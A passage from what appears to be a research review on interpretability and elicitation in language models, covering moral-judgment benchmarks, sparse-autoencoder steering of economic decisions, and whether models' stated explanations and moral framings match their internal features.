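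Alizadeh and colleagues report no such baseline. Their chat baselines do rule out one deflationary reading, that any instruction-tuned model would match ICM if given some human examples in its prompt. But chat models can already answer True/False questions, so we can't infer from their small gain how much examples would help a base model. A better comparison would put either eight randomly labelled moral claims or a large number of correctly labelled ones in the base model's prompt.

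The direct answers may also have scored too low for two reasons. A base model may favour "True" regardless of the claim, as the small Qwen model favoured YES on logic questions. Correcting for such a bias raised average accuracy in the CCS study from 62.8% to 67.2%, without any search for coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the public ICM code ended with a stray space, after which the base models tended to produce numbers instead of words. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same sentence format, so if they reused the code, their baseline has the same flaw.

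Still, random labels contain no information about right and wrong. If eight of them were enough to bring Llama-3.1-8B to 80% on Norm Bank, the model must have learned to predict the verdicts in pre-training. The objection therefore weakens the case for ICM and the idea that coherence reveals something a simple prompt could not, much more than it weakens the claim that the base model already had the ability.

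It is also unclear how reliably the search works. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the public code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They report that other researchers had similar trouble. Independently repeating the moral experiments would therefore be more useful than adding another benchmark.

### Memorised verdicts and shared opinions

Both benchmarks are public and older than the models, so some of the items and their labels may be in the training data. The longer commonsense items in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers vote. A model could have learned those votes from the original threads even if the benchmark itself was not in its training data. Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

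Wen and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a worry for their tasks because the base models did so badly when asked directly. This argument is weak if the models failed because the task was unclear, since a model that had memorised every verdict could fail in the same way until examples showed it which verdicts to produce. Scenarios written and labelled after the models' training ended would be a much better test.

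Even without memorisation, 86% accuracy means that the model agreed with a particular group of people on 86% of the items. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the benchmark's creators discarded items the annotators disagreed on. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what its participants think, not a standard of what is right. ICM should do well on such data, because labels that reflect a widely shared opinion are easy to predict from one another.

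Disputed questions are harder for these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several related methods, including a substitute for ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back into its prompt. The researchers prompted for either the accuracy of politicians' statements or the political side they favoured. Most methods detected political leaning even when prompted for accuracy. The researchers also mixed maths solutions with contested political claims, on which they wanted the methods to be unsure, and no method handled this reliably. A coherent set of moral labels could likewise reflect a political outlook, with high confidence on questions where people reasonably disagree.

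### The human-rights test

To test for social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a group's right. Base models erred in 11.97% of cases on average, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. All the methods made fewer errors when "should have the right" replaced "have the right".

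These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of moral ability. The first version describes the world as it is, and the groups include people from North Korea. A model that denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country is marked wrong, even though it describes their situation accurately. In the second version, the test expects a model to affirm every statement, so a model that always answered "True" would score perfectly. The same model would get 18% of the first version wrong, because seven of its 38 statements describe abuses such as slavery.

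ICM also has a built-in advantage because each right appears 213 times with only the group changed. Suppose a base model labels the right to education "True" for 200 groups and "False" for 13. With the 200 "True" labels in the prompt, "True" becomes more probable for the other 13 groups, and the search will tend to switch their labels to match. This removes inconsistent treatment, which is useful. But if the model had started with "False" for most groups, the same process would make it label the right "False" for all of them. Averaging the base model's probabilities for each right over all groups would show how much of the improvement comes from this pooling.

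### Discussing moral concepts and applying them

Each of these tests gives the model a short claim and asks for a verdict, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe the result as moral reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting people's verdicts is a different skill from moral reasoning. Perfectly predicting people's answers to maths problems would not make a system good at maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes too. They also note earlier evidence that models discuss moral concepts better than they apply them, and suggest that the gap may reflect a "capability overhang", an ability that suitable training or prompts could bring out.

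The experiments tested moral competence with five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and noticing what further information is needed. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public did these tasks for 12 published scenarios. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and several did better. On finding relevant features, GPT-4o's estimated score implies that raters would prefer its answer to a human's about 58% of the time.

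For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at finding those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated preference rate of about 41%. Neither the other three models nor the professional philosophers added for comparison differed significantly from the public.

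This suggests that tests which state the morally relevant fact, as most ETHICS items do, overestimate what models can do in messier situations. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores are relative to the human answers. The researchers picked the best human answer for each scenario, and these answers may have been better in the second experiment. Most raters also lived in North America in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second.

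Neither experiment tests for a capability overhang. Testing for one would require trying to elicit the missing ability, for instance by asking Claude directly whether a feature it had overlooked was morally relevant. If Claude usually answered correctly, it would have the moral knowledge but fail to apply it without a cue.

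## Steering economic decisions through internal features

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's hidden states and see whether its decisions change. In economics, they can test whether an internal feature makes the model choose safer investments.

### Adding a vector to the hidden state

The usual method is **steering**. While the model processes a prompt, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden state at one layer:

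new h = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the change and the number α sets its size. The later layers then use the new hidden state, and the model's weights stay the same. If the original hidden state is h = (1.2, 1.6), with v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the new hidden state is h + αv = (3.2, 1.6).

The hard part is finding a vector that corresponds to a concept. Some researchers get one by subtracting the hidden state for one prompt from the hidden state for a contrasting prompt. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) instead took their vectors from a **sparse autoencoder**, which rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Three members of that team had also written *Out of the (Black)Box*.

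A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes the features z, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets a feature to zero if its score is below a threshold. Training chooses the weights and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state, and the second penalises using many features. Each feature's direction is a column of W₂, and steering a feature means adding a multiple of that direction to h.

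The invented example below has three features and a hidden state of two numbers. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, the constants are zero, and the threshold is 1.8.

| Feature | Direction | Score for (1.2, 1.6) | Score after steering A by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Before steering, only C passes the threshold, and it rebuilds the hidden state exactly, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). A and B together could do the same, but with twice the penalty. Steering A also raises C, because their directions overlap. Overlap is unavoidable when there are far more features than numbers in the hidden state.

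### From 131,072 features to 46 topics

Chen and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with about nine billion weights. Google DeepMind had already published sparse autoencoders for it, including one that turns the 3,584 numbers of a layer-20 hidden state into 131,072 features, most of them unrelated to economics.

The usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and have another model describe what they have in common. Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They chose 46 topics, such as Leverage, Monetary Policy and Risk Aversion, and had a GPT model write short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each. They then scored every feature on every topic:

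score = average activity on the topic × topic's share of the feature's above-average activity

Suppose there are four topics and a feature's average activity on them is 6, 4, 2 and 0. The overall average is 3, so the first topic is 3 above average and the second is 1 above. Their shares of this combined excess are 75% and 25%. Multiplying each share by the topic's average activity gives scores of 4.5 and 1.0, so the researchers would assign the feature to the first topic. They dropped features whose activity was spread over more than about ten topics. Within each topic, they kept the highest-scoring features that together made up 80% of the total score. This left 7,278 features.

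To check the labels, they steered the top three features of each topic, one at a time, while the model answered "Give me 3 finance/economic concepts without explanation." Steering the Derivatives features produced words such as "option" and "straddle", and steering the Governance features produced "board" and "succession". The words matched the label for nearly every topic.

This is good evidence that the features affect which topic the model writes about. It is weaker evidence that they represent the concepts as an economist would use them, since a feature that only made the vocabulary of derivatives more likely would also pass. Liga and colleagues found that features which seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally". Testing for more than vocabulary requires checking whether the features change a decision the model makes.

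### Risk aversion by feature and by prompt

Chen and colleagues had the model choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasuries, and recorded the probability of each answer. They made the model more risk-averse either by adding an instruction to be "10%", "20%" and so on more risk-averse, or by leaving the prompt unchanged and steering one feature from the Risk Aversion topic, which a public catalogue describes as "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

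Steering and the instructions both made Treasuries more likely, but steering moved the probability gradually, while the instructions moved it in jumps. The jumps also appeared with GPT-5.5, a much larger model, and with steps as small as 1%.

Smooth steering is unsurprising because a small change to a hidden state normally produces a small change in the probabilities. The researchers also calibrated α so that equal steps in steering strength were meant to produce equal steps in probability. If the model starts with a probability of 0.2 for Treasuries, the target at 50% strength is 0.6, halfway from 0.2 to 1. Smooth control is useful in an experiment, but it is little evidence that the feature represents risk aversion.

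The next test is more informative, because risk aversion should make no difference to the answer. The model chose between Project Alpha, with a net present value of $12 million, and Project Beta, with $7 million. Net present value is what a project's future cash flows are worth today, minus its costs. The prompt said that both projects carried exactly the same risk, so Alpha was better. The model chose Alpha at every steering strength tested, but it eventually switched to Beta when given increasingly strong instructions to be risk-averse. These instructions could also make the model wrong about whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise, while steering left its answer correct.

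The researchers attribute these errors to "concept leakage", in which an instruction changes concepts other than the intended one. In the first investment choice, the instruction raised Risk Aversion most, but the next most affected topic changed about half as much. In the project choice, activity fell for Capital Budgeting and Cost of Capital and rose for Hedging and Beta, a measure of how strongly an asset moves with the market. The worse option was named Project Beta, which could explain part of the rise in Beta.

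A simpler explanation for the switch is that a model told to be much more risk-averse may take this as a hint that the modest-looking option is the right one. The instruction would then fail because the model misread its purpose, whether or not other concepts had changed. Adding an irrelevant instruction of the same length, such as one to be 100% more punctual, would show how much any extra text changes the topics.

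### How cleanly a single feature can be steered

Chen and colleagues state that steering changes other features much less than prompting does, but they plot the changes only for prompts. Other research suggests that the changes from steering should be shown too. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models with up to eight billion weights. He measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many features at a later layer changed by more than a small amount. He concludes that steering a feature is "rarely clean", although some features do much better than others. Statistics computed before steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is, partly predict which features do better. The prediction was weakest for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller version of the model in the finance study.

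Prompting also remains the stronger method when the aim is only to bring a concept into a text. The 2025 benchmark AxBench scores steered texts on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Sparse autoencoders did badly on it at first. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from Gemma 2 by labelling features with tagged posts from online forums, but still did not fully match prompting. The case for steering in economic experiments therefore depends on it changing fewer other things than prompting does, which needs more evidence.

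### Risk preferences and altruism

A feature or vector can be about risk without affecting choices under risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) shows this with two vectors from the same nine-billion-weight Gemma model. The first is the difference between the model's hidden states for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and for words such as "safety" and "certainty". To build the second, the researchers had the model make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, each time keeping the gamble it chose and replacing the other. They used these choices to estimate how strongly the model preferred each kind of gamble, then fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from hidden states and took its weights as the vector.

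The vector from the word lists had little effect on four standard choices, such as $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The vector fitted to the model's own choices made the model more or less willing to gamble, depending on the sign of α. The model's choices therefore depend on something other than a simple contrast between words for risk and safety, at least in the directions these methods found. This result also suggests that economists should be wary of choosing a feature for its label alone.

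In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the social preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Dictator Game, in which a player divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. The model gave away 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt described it as a selfish one.

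The researchers picked 2,048 sparse-autoencoder features that consistently aligned with the difference between the two prompts across nine wordings. They then ran the generous prompt with some of these features set to their values from the selfish prompt. Changing one group of 328 features, which were relatively more active on reasoning problems than on tasks such as judging sentiment, reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar-sized group with the opposite pattern reduced it by 1.0 point, and changing a random selection from the remaining features reduced it by 0.6.

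The first group therefore accounts for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. But the random control may be too weak a comparison. Most of the features available for it had been left out of both groups because they were seldom active on the benchmark questions, and replacing a feature's value has no effect if that value is the same under both prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the features from both groups into a steering vector and used it with prompts that called the model neither generous nor selfish. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much to send to another player, who receives a larger sum and may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector also shifted decisions in the expected direction in two other games, so its effect isn't tied to the wording of the Dictator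 Game.

To check that the vector does not simply raise numbers, the researchers applied it to three short arithmetic puzzles, and the answers barely changed. But a model may be so confident of a puzzle's answer that moderate steering has no effect. A harder test would be to have the model divide money with no other person involved, such as between two of its own savings accounts.

Other steering results are less consistent. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism vector raised Dictator Game gifts from $15 to as much as $55, but subtracting a large multiple of the vector also raised them. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues reliably moved models from equal splits towards keeping more money. Their steering was less effective in a job-search task with a sequence of decisions, where the models' choices were also less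 consistent. These results support the view that models contain internal causes of economic choices, but not that each preference can be controlled with a single vector.

### The Treasury-bill forecast for 2008

Steering can also show whether a model has information it fails to apply. Chen and colleagues had Gemma read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000–2021 and predict whether each would raise or lower 14 economic variables. They compared the average predictions with surveys, mostly of professional forecasters. The model's predictions for the three-month Treasury bill rate had a correlation of −0.40 with the professionals' forecasts. The error was concentrated in the 2008 financial crisis, when the model predicted rising rates and the forecasters predicted falling ones.

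When asked about a housing crisis, the model said that worried investors would buy Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, since strong demand raises a bill's price and lowers its rate. The model also left out the central bank. The researchers then steered the feature most strongly associated with Quantitative Easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds. They used the same α for every article and month. With steering, the model predicted that rates would fall in 2008 and explained that central banks typically cut rates in a crisis.

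Gemma must have learned that connection in training, because neither the prompt nor the feature states it. This is a small example of relevant knowledge that a model did not use until researchers intervened. It's less clear that the knowledge was hard to elicit. The researchers knew what had happened to rates and chose a feature related to the missing cause, which amounts to a strong hint. They did not report whether adding "Consider how the central bank will respond" to the prompt would have worked as well.

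### Optimism in reading the news

In another experiment, the model classified about 2.1 million overnight Reuters alerts about US firms from 2015 to 2024 as good or bad for the firm's share price. It called 67.6% of them good, although the share price rose in only 48.7% of cases. When Chen and colleagues steered a feature for positive sentiment downwards, the model called as few as 58.4% of the alerts good. Each day, an imaginary portfolio bought shares in the firms with good news and sold short those with bad news, so that it would gain if their prices fell.

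They judged the portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which for a portfolio of this kind is the average return divided by how much the returns vary:

annual Sharpe ratio = (average daily return / standard deviation of daily returns) × √252

Steering raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. For comparison, a portfolio that earns 0.10% a day with a standard deviation of 0.40% has an annualized ratio of about 4.0, based on about 252 trading days a year. Instructions to be less optimistic made the model call almost all news bad, and the most extreme instructions in either direction lowered the ratio to 0.28 and 1.67.

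Steering raised the Sharpe ratio modestly, probably by making returns steadier. Returns may have been steadier because the portfolio sold short more firms. The improvement does not seem to come from a sharper distinction between good and bad news. Without steering, the average daily return was 0.95% after good news and −0.94% after bad news, a gap of 1.89 points. With the strongest downward steering, the figures were 1.05% and −0.67%, a gap of 1.72 points.

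Chen and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the model's threshold for calling news good. Researchers can make such a shift without changing the hidden states, by requiring a probability such as 0.7 instead of 0.5 before they count an answer as positive. Villuri and colleagues used this method to correct a small model's bias towards YES. Steering would have to outperform that correction to be evidence of information beyond what the output probabilities contain.

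### Whether stated reasons match the features

Economists often ask a model to explain its forecasts and treat the explanation as an account of how it reached them. Chen and colleagues compared such explanations with the features that influenced the forecasts. They restricted the model's answer to P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain, and measured its leaning for each article as

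ℓ = log(probability of P / probability of N)

A feature's contribution to the forecast is its activity multiplied by how much ℓ changes when that activity changes slightly, added up over all the tokens in the article:

contribution = Σ activity × (∂ℓ / ∂activity)

Multiplying each feature's activity by its sensitivity is better than picking out the most active features, because a feature can be very active and have no influence on the answer. A feature with an activity of 5 contributes only 0.05 at a token if the sensitivity there is 0.01, while a feature with an activity of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

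The researchers averaged the contributions over each month's articles, combined them into the 46 topics, and averaged the absolute values over the months. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the list of topics and asked it to select the relevant ones, assign them weights totaling 100, and make a prediction. For each of the 14 variables, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of topic scores.

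They write of a "stark disconnect" in the abstract, but the results are milder, and in the main text they say that the two accounts "agree only partially". The correlation was statistically significant for ten variables, but not for state and local government spending, residential investment, the Treasury-bill rate or the rate on top-rated corporate bonds. The model was also poor at forecasting the two interest rates, for which its correlations with the professionals were negative or close to zero. Significance is easy to reach here, because with 46 topics a correlation of about 0.25 is enough at the 10% level, and two sets of scores with that correlation share only about 6% of their variation.

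Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers averaged each topic's contributions. Suppose Monetary Policy contributes +0.6 to the forecast for one article and −0.6 for another in the same month. Its internal score for that month is zero, although it mattered for both articles. If the model gives the topic 40 of its 100 points each time, the stated score is 40. Topics that push some forecasts up and others down will therefore look less important inside the model than in its explanations. Taking the absolute value for each article before averaging would remove this problem.

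The two prompts also differ. The model makes a new prediction after reading a menu of 46 topics, instead of explaining the answer that the researchers analysed, and the menu itself could change what the model attends to. The internal measure covers only one layer and fewer than 6% of the features there, and it predicts the effect of changing a feature from a very small change. A model might correctly name a topic whose features the labelling procedure had missed.

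Even so, there is little reason to trust the explanations. The Treasury-bill explanation contradicted itself, and the researchers found no variable for which the model's weights could replace a measurement. Researchers could test the explanations more directly by switching features off. If removing a topic the model had not mentioned changed the forecast, and removing one it had called important did not, the explanation would be wrong about that forecast.

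Such a result would be evidence that the model has something close to tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but not that it has more accurate economic information than it states.

### Predicting share returns from labelled features

The last experiment comes closer to testing for additional information. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the features for each Reuters alert to predict whether the firm's share price would rise. They retrained it each year on the previous four years of data, which left 2019–2024 for testing. They built a portfolio that each day bought the 20% of firms with the highest predicted chance of a rise and sold short the 20% with the lowest. For comparison, they trained the same regression on the raw vectors from the language model's final layer.

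The table gives the results for portfolios that hold equal amounts of each firm and for portfolios that hold more of larger firms.

| Input to the regression | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts | Sharpe ratio, weighted by size | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw final-layer vectors | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 labelled features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
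| 500 labelled features | 4.50 | 1.90 | 51.38% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

All these predictions are barely better than a coin toss, but a small advantage repeated over thousands of trades can produce a high Sharpe ratio. The full set of features clearly outperforms the raw vectors. The results for smaller sets are less trustworthy because the researchers chose the best features using all the training periods together. The features in a 2019 portfolio, for example, were chosen partly for how useful they were in later years.

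The autoencoder computes its features from a hidden state, so they can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. They can make that information easier for a regression to use by separating concepts, setting weak signals to zero and excluding irrelevant topics such as cooking or sport. The features also come from the middle of the model, whereas the raw vectors come from the end, where the model is preparing its next word. A regression on the raw vectors from layer 20 would show how much of the improvement comes from the features themselves.

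The experiment also doesn't show that the features contain more information than the model's answers. The portfolio based on the model's plain verdicts of good or bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24, compared with 3.67 for the raw vectors, even though the model wasn't trained on returns to give those verdicts. The two portfolios cover different years and select firms differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the written verdicts are a strong baseline. To test for unstated information, researchers would need to run the same regression on the model's probabilities for good and bad news, using the same alerts, and see whether adding the features improves its predictions.

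Gemma's training data may also include reports of what happened to some of these firms after the alerts. Chen and colleagues argue that this can't explain differences between methods that use the same model and news. Their argument holds only if both methods draw equally on what the model has memorised, and features from the middle of the model might expose more memorised information than vectors from the end. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that small models are less likely to memorise daily share returns. Testing on alerts published after the model's training ended would avoid the problem.

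The Sharpe ratios also don't show what an investor would earn, because the researchers report no trading costs and the portfolios change every day. In the earlier example, costs of 0.05% a day would halve the Sharpe ratio from 4.0 to 2.0. Costs are usually highest for small firms, and the best result falls from 5.22 to 1.99 when larger firms get more weight. Trading costs matter a great deal to an investor but less to the question of what knowledge the model holds, because a forecast can contain real information about returns and still be too expensive to trade on.

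## Whether moral representations affect moral judgments

Language models often change their moral verdict on an event when someone retells it more sympathetically. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), traced this effect inside a base model and its instruction-tuned version. A probe could tell sympathetic from condemning versions of a story in both models, but only the instruction-tuned model's verdicts depended on the difference. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning connects an existing moral representation to the verdict. Other experiments suggest that base models already have such connections and that this test may have missed them.

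### One event told in two ways

The main comparison used Google's Gemma-3-4B and 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one of them, a leader kills most of the world's population to save his own people. He narrates the sympathetic version himself, and a refugee boy who dies in the attack narrates the condemning one. The researchers asked whether the actions were justified and computed

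score = model's output score for "Yes" − output score for "No"

The framing effect is the score for the sympathetic version minus the score for the condemning one. In the instruction-tuned model, its average was 12.18 and its median 6.83. A shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 900, enough to turn odds of 30 to 1 against into 30 to 1 in favour. In the base model, the average effect was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet a linear probe identified the framing of held-out dilemmas 92% of the time in the base model and 97% of the time in the instruction-tuned one.

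To see whether the framing could influence the answer, Konrad and colleagues compared two directions in the hidden state of the last token. The framing direction is the average hidden state for sympathetic versions minus the average for condemning ones. The judgment direction is the direction that most directly raises the score for "Yes" relative to "No". At layer 25 of 34, the cosine between them was 0.31 in the instruction-tuned model (about 72 degrees) and 0.04 in the base model (almost a right angle).

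The first figure is 8.4 times the second, but the ratio is less reliable than the difference. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the base model's figure is close to chance, and a small change in it would greatly change the ratio.

### Measuring the causal effect

Alignment does not show that the model uses the framing, so the researchers also intervened. They ran the instruction-tuned model on one version of a dilemma, saved the last token's hidden state at one layer, and inserted it while the model processed another version. They measured the result as

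recovery = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

Suppose the model scores 2 on the sympathetic version and −8 on the condemning one. If inserting the condemning version's hidden state moves the score from 2 to −7, the recovery is 0.9, because the score moved 9 of the 10 points between the two versions. At layer 20, recovery was 0.89 when the inserted hidden state came from the condemning version and 0.52 when it came from the sympathetic one.

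This swap replaces the whole hidden state, including information unrelated to framing, so two narrower interventions are more convincing. Removing the four directions along which the two framings differed most cut the framing effect by 76% at layer 20, compared with at most 23% for four random directions. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average cut the effect by 59%, while doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

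These results also weaken the case for using alignment to measure whether a model uses information about framing. At layer 20, the instruction-tuned model's alignment was below 0.05, about as low as in the base model, yet changing the hidden state there had a large effect. Later layers can evidently turn information about framing into a verdict even if it doesn't yet point towards "Yes" or "No". Low alignment in the base model is therefore weak evidence that it ignores the framing. A related study of Gemma 3 4B, *Shingeki no Features*, found that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference between verdicts, so that direction alone is a poor guide to what causes the verdicts.

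### Whether the base model was answering the question

Konrad and colleagues report the swaps and removals only for the instruction-tuned model. Recovery would be almost meaningless in the base model, because the formula divides by the difference between the model's two scores, which is close to zero. The claim that the base model does not use the framing therefore rests mainly on its unchanged answers.

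That is real evidence, but the base model may not have recognised that it should answer "Yes" or "No". The same problem may have lowered base models' scores in the experiments of Alizadeh and colleagues. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which compares models' moral judgments with their actions, guards against it by counting a base model as engaging with a question only if the permitted answers together have a probability of at least 50%. Konrad and colleagues report no such check. They could also put a few answered questions about other stories in the prompt and see whether the framing effect then appears.

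The probe detects how a story is told, not whether the act is right, so the framing is also not moral knowledge in itself. Some change in the verdict may be reasonable, because the two versions sometimes mention different facts. For example, only the leader's own account says that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. On ten dilemmas whose two versions were matched for length, style and emotional vocabulary, the average effect was still 10.78. If those versions also contain the same relevant facts, the instruction-tuned model is using information that a good judge would ignore.

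The researchers found the framing effect in all ten instruction-tuned models they tested, from three model families, with averages between 3.60 and 17.75. But the contrast with base models comes from a single pair of models.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues built a direction for each of five moral foundations from about 200 short scenarios, such as one in which a girl smirks at a stranger who has dropped a phone. For each direction, they subtracted the average hidden state for breaches of social convention from the average for scenarios about that foundation.

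They then tested whether these directions match human perceptions of moral content, using Reddit posts that annotators had labelled by foundation. For each post, they measured how far its hidden state lay along the direction, then divided the distance between labelled and comparison posts by the typical spread within each group. At the best layer, this separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 in the base models. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, had an average AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The directions therefore agree modestly with human labels, though choosing the best layer for each foundation somewhat overstates the agreement.

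In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation grew steadily towards the last layer, but in larger Qwen2.5 models it often reversed in the middle layers. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of cases across layers and foundations, compared with 4% after instruction tuning. But in Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced the separation for all five foundations.

Yu and colleagues also looked for sparse-autoencoder features with directions similar to those of the moral foundations. GPT-5.1 described the features based on texts that activated them, and human experts corrected about 8% of the descriptions. Some features fit their foundation well. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, separate care features respond to physical suffering and emotional distress. Others apparently have little to do with morality despite the similar direction. One feature assigned to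 authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one assigned to fairness responds to the quality of scientific studies.

### Steering along a foundation

To test for causal effects, the researchers added each foundation's vector to the last token's hidden state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. They limited the vector's length to 20% of the hidden state's usual length, and computed the model's expected answer on a five-point scale. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the strength of steering.

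The changes were often small. Based on the published slopes, steering at full strength raised the score by about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 in the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.03 and 0.52. In the Qwen models, the base versions were instead about two to four times as responsive as the instruction-tuned ones. Steering with the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to a foundation worked at least as well as the original vector in most cases tested.

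Some of these results could occur if the vector simply made high ratings more likely, but a second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. Yu and colleagues steered the models along the difference between care and authority and gave them another values questionnaire, correcting for each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. According to psychological theory, the models should then put more weight on values such as universalism and less on tradition and conformity. The changes matched this prediction in 64 of 84 cases. All three base Qwen2.5 models moved as predicted on every value measured, while the base Mistral model did so on none.

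Within the main range of steering strengths, accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. The test could hardly have detected damage in one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because its accuracy without steering was 26% on four-option questions, which is close to guessing. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, steering with sparse-autoencoder features lowered accuracy more, by up to 3.45 points.

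### Whether base models connect representations to verdicts

These results do not support the general claim that moral representations in base models have no effect on moral judgments. Liga and colleagues provide stronger evidence against that claim, because they removed components that the models normally use.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Answer measured | Result in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
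| Konrad and colleagues | The telling of a story | "Yes" or "No" | No average change in the one model tested |
| Yu and colleagues | Added a foundation's vector | Questionnaire ratings | Changes in all seven models, very small in Mistral |
| Liga and colleagues | Removed the output of ten attention heads | Completion of a phrase ending in "is morally" | Weaker verdicts in all seven models |

The form of the question probably explains part of the disagreement. An evaluative word naturally follows a phrase ending in "is morally", so such a phrase suits a base model better than a long story followed by a question. Researchers could test this by having Gemma's base model complete a sentence about each of the 100 dilemmas and measuring the framing effect again.

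The studies agree more about where moral representations come from. Yu and colleagues found them in every base model, and instruction tuning strengthened some and weakened others. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, which covers 13 models and six moral systems, similarly finds that the moral signal models use in their judgments can be recovered in base models. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) reshapes this signal more than later training on preferences does.

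### What would make it tacit knowledge

Davies's causal condition requires cases with a common meaning to have their effects through a common mechanism. A representation that doesn't affect the verdict fails this condition, even if a probe can read it accurately. If Konrad and colleagues are right about the base model, it has no tacit knowledge of framing where its verdicts are concerned. But the same representation may well affect how the model continues the story, for instance whether the next paragraph is forgiving or angry. So whether it counts as tacit knowledge can depend on which behaviour we are trying to explain.

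The instruction-tuned model comes closer to meeting the condition, because ten heads account for more than half the framing effect. But that figure is an average over the dilemmas, and a common mechanism would have to work in individual cases too. The rule would also be something like "call an act justified if the story is sympathetic". A model could have tacit knowledge of that rule in Davies's sense, but few people would call it moral knowledge.

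The heads that Liga and colleagues found are a better candidate, since they affect verdicts on many phrases in both base and instruction-tuned models. But they respond to cruelty much as they do to rudeness or carelessness, so they seem to implement evaluation in general. To isolate the moral part, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from eight models with up to about three billion weights, half of them base models. In seven of the eight, this weakened verdicts on moral pairs by 2–11%, and verdicts on other pairs by less or not at all. Information that a question is specifically moral therefore seems to have a small causal role in the verdicts.

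Steering a model by adding a vector to its hidden state gives weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than removing one, because the added vector can alter the answer even if the model never makes that change to its hidden state when it processes ordinary text.

### Steering towards virtue

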